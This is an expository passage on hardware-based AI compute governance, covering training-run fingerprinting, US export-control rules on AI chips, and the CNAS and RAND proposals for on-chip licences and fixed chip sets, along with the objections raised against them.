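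Their method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The training data doesn't exist when the run starts, so the developer cannot use it to compute a seed. This was a minor limitation in 2023, but developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models that reason.

Proving what data went into a model also does not reveal models that the developer never declared. Choi and colleagues compared their protocol to the New START treaty, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's declared nuclear launchers. Finding undeclared models would still depend on the chips' fingerprints and the register.

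### Objections and replies

**Inexact computation.** Hardware can produce slightly different results when it repeats a calculation. Proof of learning allows for these differences, but a fingerprint matches only if the weights are identical. The developer must therefore save the exact weights when a chip takes a snapshot, or make its computations exactly repeatable. Inspectors who repeat a segment of training can still accept small differences, but this leaves some room for cheating. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss very small changes to the weights.

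Shavit deliberately leaves out small training runs, which spares universities and ordinary computer users from inspection. This exemption becomes a bigger drawback as algorithms improve. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that a developer can improve an existing model with further training that typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

A developer might also disguise one large run as many small ones. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, could pass as 58 separate runs of 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The seed helps prevent this, because if every declared run has to begin from certified random weights, no run can secretly continue from an earlier one. A developer that openly built on an earlier model would have to declare the link, and inspectors could add together the operations used in both runs.

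Spreading a training run over several data centres doesn't hide it from inspectors, who can sample registered chips at any site. Runs on unregistered hardware could escape inspection. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one run exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep pace with frontier training. If they could do so on consumer hardware, the scheme would lose its main advantage, that it needs to monitor only a small number of specialised chips.

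A chip used for inference, or running a finished model for users, also holds weights in its memory. The fingerprint of those weights should match the one from the end of a training run that inspectors have already approved. But the match wouldn't show what people were using the model for. Some models also now perform better when they compute for longer before answering, and Ansari points out that limits on training compute don't account for this improvement. An agreement meant to govern how AI is used would need other checks.

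**Compromised chips.** An owner could try to disable the logging or steal the signing key. Because Shavit's Prover admits inspectors and fears being caught, tamper-evident hardware may be enough, and Ansari considers it the right standard. A state laboratory could probably alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be too expensive to be plausible. A flaw hidden in the design or at the factory would be worse, since every chip from the production line would have it. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the drawbacks of on-chip verification for this reason, and both parties to a treaty would have to worry about hidden flaws.

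Shavit acknowledges that chips already sold without the logging function are a problem. Some might accept new firmware, and inspectors could physically watch large collections of the rest until they became obsolete, which would take years. Ansari repeats a CNAS estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Continued sales of chips without logging in the meantime lengthen the wait.

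### What is ready and what is still missing

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each part of the scheme would take to develop. Their figures are rough, and they assume an adversary with the resources of a state.

| Part of the scheme | Estimated time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' training transcripts | Under 1 year | The records are extremely sensitive |
| Chips that log fingerprints | 1–5 years | Existing chips may not be secure enough |
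| Proof that a transcript explains the fingerprints | 1–3 years | It may be impossible to rule out every other explanation |
| Repeating parts of a run | 1–5 years | Inspectors need access to code, even if only inside a secure computer |
| A data centre trusted by both sides | 1–6 years | It might require new AI chips |

Scher and Thiergart observe that inspectors could replace some of the technology by reading the code running on the chips, which would take much less engineering. But when governments would most want an agreement, they might guard that code as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

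Eight months later, Baker and colleagues still found "unsolved technical problems" and severe security challenges in having the chip itself do the verification. The work they say remains includes developing secure, openly published hardware designs and a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its design. Rerunning parts of a training run also requires trusted clusters and better tests for data and code designed to fool inspectors. They think all of this is achievable, but expect that determined states will be able to get around the technical methods until there is substantial progress.

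Ansari rated the methods similarly in April 2026, judging that physical inspections are possible now and chip registers need only ordinary engineering, while proof of training and on-chip counting of operations still need research. Ansari also rated software that checks a chip's location as nearly ready, which helps export-control enforcement more than treaty verification. Some researchers have begun testing measurements from outside the chip. For example, Kimpson (2026) used a single Nvidia H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

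## First steps by the US government, 2023 to January 2025

In April 2023, a month after Shavit published the scheme for fingerprinting training runs, Jason Matheny suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that controls be built into AI chips. Matheny was the president of RAND and a former White House official. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) listed such controls as a potential "moon shot" for the Defense Department to fund. The controls would prevent anyone from developing large models without security safeguards, but Matheny did not describe how they would work.

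Matheny also recommended strong export controls on leading AI chips, with licences for harmless uses provided the chips could be slowed down remotely. His third proposal was to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models. His sample thresholds were 1,000 AI chips for clusters, 10<sup>27</sup> "bit operations" for training runs and 100 billion weights for models. If a calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, the training threshold is about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, not far below the 10<sup>26</sup> that President Biden chose six months later.

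Senator Mike Rounds asked Matheny about an open letter calling for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. According to the trade newspaper Defense Daily, Matheny replied that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to negotiate, and pointed to the chip export controls as a suitable first step.

### An exemption for chips with limited connections

In the October 2023 rule that tightened the chip controls, BIS raised a similar idea. It asked for technical ways to stop controlled chips from working together in the large numbers needed to train powerful models with both civilian and military uses. BIS could then exempt chips with such a limit from 3A090 and 4A090, the entries on the US control list for advanced AI chips and the computers containing them.

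BIS gave the example of a product containing up to 256 AI chips, along with ordinary processors and network cards. The chips could exchange data quickly with each other, but data going into the product, out of it, or both would be limited to one gigabyte per second. The devices in the product would identify themselves to each other with digital signatures, each using a secret key stored in a tamper-proof part of the device.

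The limit would work because groups of chips training the same model must regularly combine their changes to its weights. For a model with 70 billion two-byte weights, a full exchange is 140 gigabytes. That takes 140 seconds at one gigabyte per second, so 100,000 exchanges would take more than five months. At 400 gigabytes per second, the speed of the links on Nvidia's H800, they would take about ten hours. Slowing data in one direction is enough, since each group has to both send its own changes and receive the other groups' changes.

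A set of 256 H100s working at 40% of their top speed could train a model like Chinchilla in about 66 days, but a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 31 years. The example therefore allowed medium-sized models and ruled out the largest, unless developers found a way to train across several sets. Developers have since learned to exchange updates less often. One run that Ansari describes had 38 minutes between updates, in which a set could send more than two terabytes, enough for every weight of a trillion-parameter model. The limit would also do little to restrict inference, because each set could serve different users.

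In the same rule, BIS had removed link speed from its test for controlled chips. Its example would have restored link speed in a stricter form, applied to a whole set of chips and protected by cryptography.

The exemption appealed to sellers because it could help them reach the Chinese market, where licence applications for the most powerful data-centre chips faced a presumption of denial. An exempt version of a chip would no longer need a licence under those two entries, although BIS could still restrict sales to particular buyers.

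The offer was also risky for manufacturers, who would have had to pay for a design first. BIS wrote only that it "could" exempt such chips, and it did not explain how it would test them. It had also just restricted Nvidia's A800 and H800, which were designed to comply with the 2022 rule. BIS did ask what a solution would cost, how long it would take to reach the market and whether anyone would buy it. It also asked for specific proposals that would be difficult to circumvent.

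### How companies and researchers answered

BIS extended the comment deadline to 17 January 2024, and its docket listed 41 comments by mid-February. Many of them were more concerned with whether BIS would restrict renting chips through cloud services, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024). The requests it reports from chip firms were about paperwork. Intel wanted to send BIS fewer notifications, and AMD wanted a licence exception for hardware to also cover related software.

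The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, answered the question about technical limits with a one-paragraph "cautionary note". It warned that the cost would go well beyond designing the mechanism, because foreign customers would avoid American chips if they feared that the US government could monitor them. It also doubted that anyone could track semiconductors this way when the industry ships over a trillion a year.

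The point about tracking was weak because BIS had asked only about advanced AI chips, a tiny share of that trillion, and its example limited the chips' connections without tracking them. The concern about lost sales was more relevant. BIS had asked about demand, and foreign customers had the same reason to avoid the Clipper chip. But the association didn't estimate lost sales, development costs or timing, so BIS learned little about whether its example was practical.

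Software companies raised a related problem but did not connect it to hardware. SIIA's *Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association to interim final rule* (2024) argued that cloud providers could not report what models their customers were training, because customers encrypt their data and regard the size and content of a training run as trade secrets. A signed count of operations from the chip might have given BIS some of this information without exposing the rest. SIIA answered four of BIS's questions but skipped the one about technical limits. BSA (2023), another software trade group, also concentrated on cloud services and on rules about foreign employees.

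The most enthusiastic answer came from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that had published the open letter calling for a pause. In *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) argued that hardware controls would be harder to evade than ordinary export controls and would let American firms sell to low-risk Chinese customers. They expected the cost to chipmakers to be modest because existing chips already had many of the necessary security features.

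The institute had tested part of the idea with Mithril Security, a start-up. They put an AI model in a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor so a borrower could run the model without being able to copy its weights. The model's owner received a reliable record of how much computing the borrower did and could switch the model off. Chaudhry and Klein acknowledged that the demonstration was too slow for practical use and that some attacks on the hardware remained possible. The demonstration also covered only inference, while BIS had asked about training.

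Chaudhry and Klein's plans for later projects were closer to BIS's question. Under these plans, chips might need remote approval to work in a cluster above a certain size, or an authority might allocate the computing time required for a large training run. They recommended that BIS require trusted execution environments on advanced chips and support independent tests of their security. Their comment was dated 21 February, five weeks after the deadline.

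Weeks after CNAS proposed operating licences for chips, its experts gave BIS more conventional advice. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) called for a chip registry and random inspections, as Shavit had. The experts estimated that, without better enforcement, smugglers might be able to bring thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year into China by 2025.

The same comment contains a good reason to doubt BIS's example, though it was not offered as one. According to the comment, training a leading model for a narrower task, such as writing code, predicting protein sequences or guiding a robot, took only tens to hundreds of controlled chips, and such models were likely to become increasingly useful for the military and surveillance purposes that worried BIS. A legally exported set of 256 chips could have trained many of them.

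### Reporting large training runs

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, five days after BIS's rule appeared in the *Federal Register*. He told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The reports had to cover the companies' training plans, how they protected the model weights and how the models had performed in safety tests. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if trained mainly on biological sequences.

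One H100 working at 40% of its top speed would take about 2.9 million days to reach the general threshold, so a company would need about 32,000 of them to reach it in three months. Owners also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which would take roughly 100,000 H100s at full speed. Both thresholds were high for 2023, when the largest clusters held tens of thousands of chips.

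Biden's order resembled Matheny's reporting proposal, but it involved no controls in the chips. Each company would calculate its own total and send it to the government.

The Commerce Department began turning President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI into detailed rules in 2024. In January, it proposed requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers of advanced AI models and owners of large computing clusters. BIS had not finalised that rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

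### Data-centre security and the AI Diffusion Rule

In October 2024, BIS also began letting foreign data centres apply for "validated end user" status. An approved centre could receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment, as long as it met security conditions. This gave sellers some of the benefits of the exemption BIS had suggested in 2023, without requiring them to redesign their chips. BIS had not created that exemption by the time Biden left office.

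The AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to export advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, to any country. The rule made exceptions for trusted buyers and countries. When reviewing applications, officials would consider how risky the destination was, how much computing power the buyer wanted and what security the buyer had agreed to. BIS wanted the largest clusters to be in places with a low risk of diversion, while allowing other countries enough chips to benefit from AI.

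The AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three tiers and capped the computing power that the middle tier could buy. Chip companies objected that this tier included more than 20 NATO allies, including Poland, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). They also argued that the cap would push customers towards foreign chips, even inferior ones.

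*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal from outside government, recommended that BIS also use hardware-enabled mechanisms. Its suggestions included operating licences that work offline, verifying chips' locations from signal delays, and selling chips in fixed sets with slow outside connections, a version of an example BIS gave in 2023.

BIS announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply. It described the rule as a burden on American companies and an insult to the countries in the second tier. In its place, BIS issued guidance on diversion and on the use of chips for Chinese AI. For example, it warned that Americans might need permission to support work that they knew could help train models for companies based in China. Whether they needed permission depended on what they knew about their customers, and the chips themselves provided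 no evidence.

### Whether BIS steered researchers towards export controls

BIS's request may have encouraged researchers to design chip mechanisms for export controls rather than for treaties, and it clearly affected how some of them presented their work. RAND's January 2024 paper took its subtitle from the heading of BIS's question. The Future of Life Institute had recently campaigned for a pause in AI development, but its comment to BIS opened with chip smuggling and the interests of American companies. In January 2024, CNAS also recommended using the mechanisms mainly on chips already under export control.

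But interest in export controls predated the request. Matheny had already suggested licensing chips that could be slowed down remotely, and had dismissed a verifiable pause. CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, both published studies of chip smuggling in October 2023, so they must have started work before BIS made its request.

The request also asked how to prevent large training runs, which was Shavit's concern too, rather than how to stop smuggling, which became the focus later. A chip built to BIS's example would have had the same limit in the United States as in China, and it would not have revealed its location. The Chip Security Act would require chips to do so, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025). BIS probably influenced how researchers justified their designs more than which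 problems they chose. They could now try to persuade a government agency and cite a possible commercial reward for chipmakers, at a time when no government was negotiating a treaty that would need such chips.

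## The CNAS and RAND designs of January 2024

In January 2024 two think tanks, CNAS and RAND, described how an AI chip could enforce rules on whoever held it. Shavit's scheme relied on owners who had agreed to keep records and admit inspectors, but the new designs also had to work on exported chips whose holders had made no such agreement.

CNAS released *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, on 8 January in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Ten days later RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, an 81-page working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. CNAS proposed a security component for every high-performance data-centre AI chip and a programme for getting chipmakers to include it. RAND concentrated on two mechanisms: a licence that is used up as the chip computes, and a "fixed set" of chips that can exchange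 data at high speed only with one another.

### The CNAS security module

CNAS began by arguing that export controls must be broad to be effective, but that broad controls drive customers away from American firms and give foreign manufacturers a reason to remove American parts from their products. It argued that rules built into the chip would let the government target particular users and uses instead.

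The central part of the design is a hardened security module, which checks that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date. If the chip needs an operating licence, the module also checks for a current one issued for that particular chip. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating.

Ordinary firmware signing checks only that the firmware is genuine. CNAS's module also requires the newest version, so that owners have to install the repair when someone finds a flaw.

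Once the module has checked the software, outsiders have a reason to trust the chip's signed reports. The chip's user makes a claim about a training run, such as how many operations it took or which dataset it used, and a trusted execution environment confirms it. CNAS suggested that developers could use these reports to comply with President Biden's executive order. The order set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, so a developer might have to prove what data it used as well as how many operations. To prove what data was used, CNAS pointed to the protocol by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud.

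A user with something to hide would make no claim, so the design also needs operating licences, which the issuer can refuse to renew. Because the module does not show who owns a chip, CNAS also wanted governments to track ownership and, where necessary, inspect chips for tampering.

Chips on sale in January 2024 already had some of these components. CNAS thought that firms could add most of the rest with moderate effort, and that the main difficulty would be protecting the module from someone with physical access to the chip.

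### Three levels of adversary

CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone trying to defeat a mechanism, including an ordinary company dodging a regulation. It distinguishes three settings, which O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues later adopted in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). In a **minimally adversarial** setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a **covertly adversarial** setting, they will spend a great deal but still want to avoid discovery. In an **openly adversarial** setting, they will spend very heavily and do not care who finds out.

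An American cloud company reporting its training runs would usually belong in the first setting. A government cheating on a treaty it has signed belongs in the second, which Shavit also assumed. A state laboratory working on smuggled chips belongs in the third, because it loses nothing if someone learns it has opened the chips.

The use that CNAS put first, enforcing export controls, can therefore require the strongest protection. CNAS dealt with this by proposing to introduce the mechanisms in stages:

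1. Manufacturers send firmware updates to exported chips, adding an early operating licence tied to the terms of the export licence.
2. They make chips tamper-evident, which may be enough wherever inspectors can visit occasionally.
3. They harden later generations towards full tamper-proofing, so that inspections matter less.

CNAS intended the first stage, which has the weakest protection, for exports to countries where diversion was likely, but only exports that the government already planned to allow. If a smuggler defeated the early licence, the United States would be no worse off than if it had sold the same chips without one. It could be worse off if officials had approved extra sales because they trusted the licence.

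CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. It expected that developing and deploying its mechanisms as a whole would most likely take years, or months in the most optimistic case. It wanted work to start early because the need for effective controls could become acute within several years. A government could require the features in new chips and leave them switched off until they were needed.

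### What CNAS asked of government and industry

Chipmakers would have to do most of the development, but in January 2024 no customers were asking them for chips that could block their own use. CNAS therefore recommended "advance export market commitments", an idea borrowed from vaccine commitments in which a government guarantees a market for a product before anyone has developed it. The Commerce Department would promise better access to foreign markets to firms that built specified security features into their export-controlled chips. For example, it could promise not to extend controls to new countries, or to relax its presumption of denying licenses for sales to lower-risk customers in China.

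The promise would cost no public money, and it was firmer than BIS's statement three months earlier that the agency "could" exempt chips with technical limits. But the promise's value depends on the government keeping the market closed to chips without the features. Sales to China are the most attractive reward, but chips sold there would also face the most capable attackers. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* later tied the reward to certification, proposing that buyers in less trusted countries could import additional chips, up to a limit of around 1,700, if the chips were certified "High Security".

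CNAS wanted the White House to set up a working group, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to get the mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre chips. NIST would also coordinate funding for research outside the chip firms into technologies such as tamper-proof enclosures. Other officials would have friendly experts attack the chips and would pay outsiders who reported flaws. CNAS suggested starting with a public prize for finding weaknesses in chips already on sale. The Commerce Department could then allow exports to more difficult destinations as the security features proved reliable.

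The State and Commerce Departments would meanwhile seek agreement with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. CNAS considered this manageable because few countries help make the most advanced chips.

### RAND's offline licence

An offline licence makes a chip stop working unless its owner keeps supplying new permissions. A regulator therefore does not have to rely on sending a smuggled chip a signal to switch off, which may fail because, as Petrie (2025) points out, the chip may be in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. The owner can fetch the permissions on another computer and transfer them to the chip, so the chip never needs its own connection.

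The RAND and CNAS papers both proposed offline licences, though RAND's gave more attention to how a chip would measure its own use. An offline licence is an operating licence that the chip can check by itself, separate from the export licence for the chip's sale. O'Gara and colleagues, who include the RAND paper's lead author, divide the mechanism into three parts: the licence, a meter that measures use, and a "throttling action" that stops or slows the chip when its allowance runs out.

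Neither think tank specified a complete design. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, filled in the steps three months later:

1. The regulator signs a small file containing the identity of one chip, an allowance and a licence number.
2. The chip checks the signature, compares the identity with its own, and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has used.
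3. It permanently records the number, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

In the second step, the signature check stops owners from writing their own licences, the identity check stops them from using one licence on more than one chip, and the number check stops them from using the same licence twice.

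Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, about the speed of an H100, it would last a week. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. RAND had listed several other quantities to meter, which reveal more about the work a chip is doing.

| What the chip counts | What the count reflects |
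|---|---|
| Uses of its floating-point units, which handle fractions | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Uses of its integer units | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Weights, training data and intermediate results |
| Data sent over fast links to other chips | Training or inference spread over several chips |
| Data sent over the slower connection to the host computer | Saving checkpoints, loading data, training on several chips |
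| Energy, or clock cycles | How heavily someone is using the chip |

Nvidia's chips already count arithmetic operations and record how heavily their memory and links are used. According to CNAS, RAND therefore expected metering to add no more overhead than users already tolerated. But the existing counters help owners manage their machines, and a licence requires counters that the owner cannot falsify.

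### A licence as a compute budget

Suppose that a chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the top speed of an H100. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so in that time the chip can do

10<sup>15</sup> × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations

A regulator could write that number of operations into the licence instead of an expiry date, making the licence a compute budget. If the chip worked at 40% of its top speed, which is more realistic, the budget would last 75 days. A licence for 30 days' worth of clock cycles would run out after 30 days of use, when the chip, at that speed, had done only about 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

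The table shows what different numbers of chips could do with one such budget each.

| Chips | Total operations | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 training run about 400 times, or less than 0.5% of Chinchilla |
| 1,000 | 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Chinchilla about four times |
| 38,600 | 10<sup>26</sup> | One run at the general reporting threshold in Biden's order |

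A single chip thus falls far below the executive order's threshold, and a thousand chips would need more than three years of licence renewals to reach it. Regulators would have to add up all the licences they gave each owner, because each chip tracks only its own allowance. They would also have to watch for owners who applied under several names.

The licences would do less to constrain a large company. One with 100,000 chips would need 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations a month to keep them all running at full speed, perhaps mostly to answer its customers' questions. The licences would let it use about 40% of that budget for a single run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations instead. A regulator could not prevent the run by cutting the budget without also restricting the company's ordinary business.

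A meter that records only the total number of operations cannot show what the chips were used for. A thousand chips' monthly budget of operations might train four models like Chinchilla, let one such model read or write about 18 trillion tokens (by the usual estimate of two operations per weight for each token), or forecast the weather.

RAND's other counters would help narrow down what chips are being used for. Chips that exchange a lot of data and regularly save checkpoints are probably training a model. But inference on a large model can also produce traffic between chips, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that users could add irrelevant calculations to disguise their work. Even a reliable sign of training would not show whether the finished model was meant for medical research or for weapons.

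Long licences let a smuggled chip work for longer, while short ones require more administration and can use up the chip's memory. Petrie suggests recording used licences in fuses that can each be burned only once, of which a chip has perhaps tens or hundreds free. If each licence burned one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences but eight years with monthly ones. Owners also lose whatever is left on a licence when the chip loses power, unless the chip has rewritable memory that outsiders cannot alter.

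### The fixed set

Licences count each chip's work separately, so they do not show whether a thousand licensed chips belong to a thousand customers or are all training one model. RAND's second mechanism limits which chips can work together at high speed. The manufacturer assembles a fixed set of chips, called a pod, and authorises each chip to make fast connections only to others in the pod. Data can still enter and leave, but too slowly for several pods to train a large model together. The chips test for changes such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and shut down if they find one.

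AI hardware already comes in groups of this kind for engineering reasons. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, cites a cloud machine with eight H100s and an Nvidia rack in which 72 newer chips share fast links. Owners now connect many such groups over a data-centre network, and RAND's mechanism would limit their ability to do so. At the speed in the licence example, a set of 72 chips would take about 44 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

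The outside connection has to be very slow for this to work. *Optimized Network Architectures for Large Language Model Training with Billions of Parameters* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) found that training performance is nearly the best possible even if only small groups of chips have fast links among all their members. Traffic between the groups is light by comparison, so a limit that only made outside connections slower than those inside the set might hardly affect a developer. BIS's October 2023 example, which RAND's design closely resembles, was strict enough to matter because it allowed a set of 256 chips only one gigabyte per second of outside communication.

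In a December 2024 paper, CNAS calls the fixed set "bandwidth bottlenecking" and prefers a version that the exporter can adjust after the sale. It suggests giving each chip an updatable list of approved partners, so that the chip refuses or slows connections to any others. Alternatively, chips could count the devices on their fast network and slow down if there were too many. An adjustable limit could keep up with new training methods, but anyone who learned to forge an adjustment could remove the limit.

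A set that nobody can change is also hard to maintain. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and a replacement looks much like the unauthorised extra chip that the set must reject. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open problem, along with which equipment should enforce the limit. A network switch can detect only the devices connected directly to it. Management software covers the whole cluster, but it varies between suppliers and may be easy to tamper with. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves a chip and giving the decryption keys to only a limited number of other chips. The H100 already has encryption hardware for its connection to the host computer, but its fast links would probably need more.

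A smuggled chip with an offline licence becomes useless when its allowance runs out, whereas a smuggled fixed set keeps working indefinitely within its limit and can run trained models for as many users as it has capacity for. But a fixed set needs no renewals, so an honest buyer does not depend on a foreign regulator to keep a data centre running.

Training methods that need less communication between sites make fixed sets less effective. O'Gara and colleagues expect these methods to weaken licences less, because a chip uses up its allowance wherever the chips it works with are located.

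### Attackers, old chips and keys

The most obvious objection to both designs is that the attacker owns the chip. CNAS notes that Nvidia did not design the H100's protection for confidential data to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. That was reasonable for a feature meant to protect a customer from outsiders, but here the customer may be the attacker.

RAND worried most about attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. If an attack requires expensive equipment and delicate work on each chip, a laboratory might unlock a few dozen without assembling a large cluster. According to Petrie, RAND also proposed measuring use in several ways and comparing the readings, so that an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently. Petrie adds that the owner should lose the rest of the licence if the readings don't match.

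This reply works better for licences than for fixed sets, because an attacker has to defeat the licence on every chip it wants to use. O'Gara and colleagues point out that with fixed sets, a few compromised devices might be enough to carry updates between otherwise intact sets. The attack would then be worthwhile even if each of those devices were very expensive to alter.

Designers also have to choose whether to put the mechanism in hardware or firmware. Hardware is harder to defeat, but Rohlf notes that it costs more per chip, is difficult to change and takes up space that could hold more computing circuits. Firmware is cheaper and more flexible, but Rohlf assumes that a determined state will extract it and search it for flaws. CNAS's compulsory updates would fix such a flaw only on chips that still obeyed the module. A holder who had already used the flaw to switch off the licence check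 would have no reason to install the update.

Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small security circuits through the chip's computing logic. Each circuit must have received recent authorisation for its part of the chip to work, so an attacker has no single module to remove. Such a chip would have to be designed and manufactured from scratch.

Millions of chips have already been sold without any mechanism. CNAS's first stage relied on firmware updates, and Petrie thought these could bring offline licensing to existing chips within a year. The H100's published documentation describes signed firmware and protection against reinstalling old versions. Petrie inferred that the chip must also have the secure memory the licence needs, but not how much of that memory was free. A proof of concept might take three months, and a more robust version six months.

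Getting owners to install the update is harder than writing it. Petrie suggests making it a legal requirement, or a condition of keeping a warranty or a presumption of approval for future purchases. Those incentives would work on a company that planned to buy more chips legally, but someone who already had a warehouse of smuggled chips could ignore them. Rohlf argues that the mechanism gives no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, because an adversary will use the others. He points to reports that China would start 18 semiconductor projects in 2024. His argument seems too strong for export controls, where making chips scarcer or more expensive is still useful, but it is a serious objection to any treaty that relies on licences alone.

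**Key management.** Anyone who obtained the regulator's secret key could issue unlimited licences to every chip in the scheme. The manufacturer's firmware key is just as sensitive, since its holder could sign a version that skips the licence check, and an employee might do this without stealing anything. Petrie proposes that several regulators sign each licence, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. RAND had also raised the possibility of requiring several parties to agree, including companies as well as governments. Requiring multiple signatures protects against a stolen key and against one government cutting off another's chips on its own, but the larger the share that must sign, the more easily members can obstruct renewals.

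Petrie would keep chipmakers out of the licensing decision because they have a commercial interest in approving licences. They could still deliver the signed files, so the regulator would not have to run the servers. Owners might save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. A year's supply would keep a chip running for a year after a ban, so Petrie wants chips to attest that they have used their old licences before they receive more.

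CNAS's later paper states that an offline licence does not imply the power to shut down a chip at will, and it disclaims support for such a power. The licence issuer cannot shut the chip down immediately, but refusing to renew the licence has the same effect once the allowance already on the chip runs out. The owner is guaranteed only that allowance.

### How the two reports ranked their uses

CNAS put export-control enforcement ahead of international agreements. Most of its recommendations concern the Commerce Department, export markets or export-controlled chips, while agreements on reporting compute appear in its advice about talking to allies.

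RAND's subtitle shows its priority by referring to exempting products from the two control-list entries in BIS's request. The abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, lists the paper's topics as "export control–related policy objectives", threats to the mechanisms, and protections against those threats, and does not mention a treaty.

Neither ranking shows a loss of interest in treaties. CNAS argued that on-chip verification could let governments consider alternatives to slow and complex institutions like the IAEA, Shavit's model. In an interview with *Wired* that CNAS (2024) republished, Fist compared the mechanisms to the seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests and so make treaty limits on them possible.

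The mechanisms also fit both purposes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) later took up offline licensing as a "pause button" that would let governments or an international body halt the largest AI projects. The proposal used the same kind of compute budget, but a different authority would decide on renewals.

Official interest in Washington centred on export control. In July 2024 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill with a section directing the Commerce Department to report on the feasibility of on-chip mechanisms for export control. By December, CNAS was advising policymakers to concentrate on mechanisms they could introduce immediately, such as checking which country a chip was in. It suggested adding others later, including offline licences and bandwidth limits, once researchers had made them resistant to tampering.

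## The expert workshop and early criticism, 2024

Specialists began assessing the January designs within months. In 2024 RAND brought 13 experts together to consider four hardware options, and in August researchers in hardware security, machine learning and AI policy held another workshop. O'Gara and colleagues drew on the August discussions for their 2025 paper. Two of its ten authors, Kulp and Petrie, had designed offline licences, but others, such as Vincent Immler and Aydin Aysu, were academics who study attacks on hardware.

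The August workshop produced open questions instead of a recommended design. O'Gara and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to work out how to adapt existing security features for governing AI and protect them against tampering, without disrupting AI training. Buyers pay for an AI chip's speed, so they are unlikely to want a mechanism that slows the chip much.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), published a month before the August workshop, had listed similar gaps. These included how secure the trusted execution environments on AI chips were, and how to update a chip's governance firmware while the chip is running without giving attackers a way in. The second gap matters for CNAS's plan to make updates compulsory. A third was whether anyone could build an enforceable way to export chips under set conditions. CNAS had already proposed rewarding manufacturers for building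 one.

### A security engineer's objections

Rohlf, the security researcher who had compared the mechanisms in the RAND and CNAS papers to digital rights management, also doubted the reason for having them. Both papers treat the compute used in training as a guide to what a model can do. Rohlf accepted that larger models score better on standard tests, but he thought people mostly assumed that larger models were more dangerous and almost never supported this with data.

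Most of Rohlf's other objections concerned attackers with the resources of a state. They could buy many chips and practise on them, for example by disturbing a chip's operation until it makes an error they can exploit, or by measuring physical signals that leak its secrets. Trusted execution environments also have a record of software flaws, partly because programmers usually write their code in C, which makes memory errors easy. Rohlf also expected states to target the source code, the computers of the engineers writing it and the suppliers of other software it uses, so they might not need to find a flaw in the finished chip.

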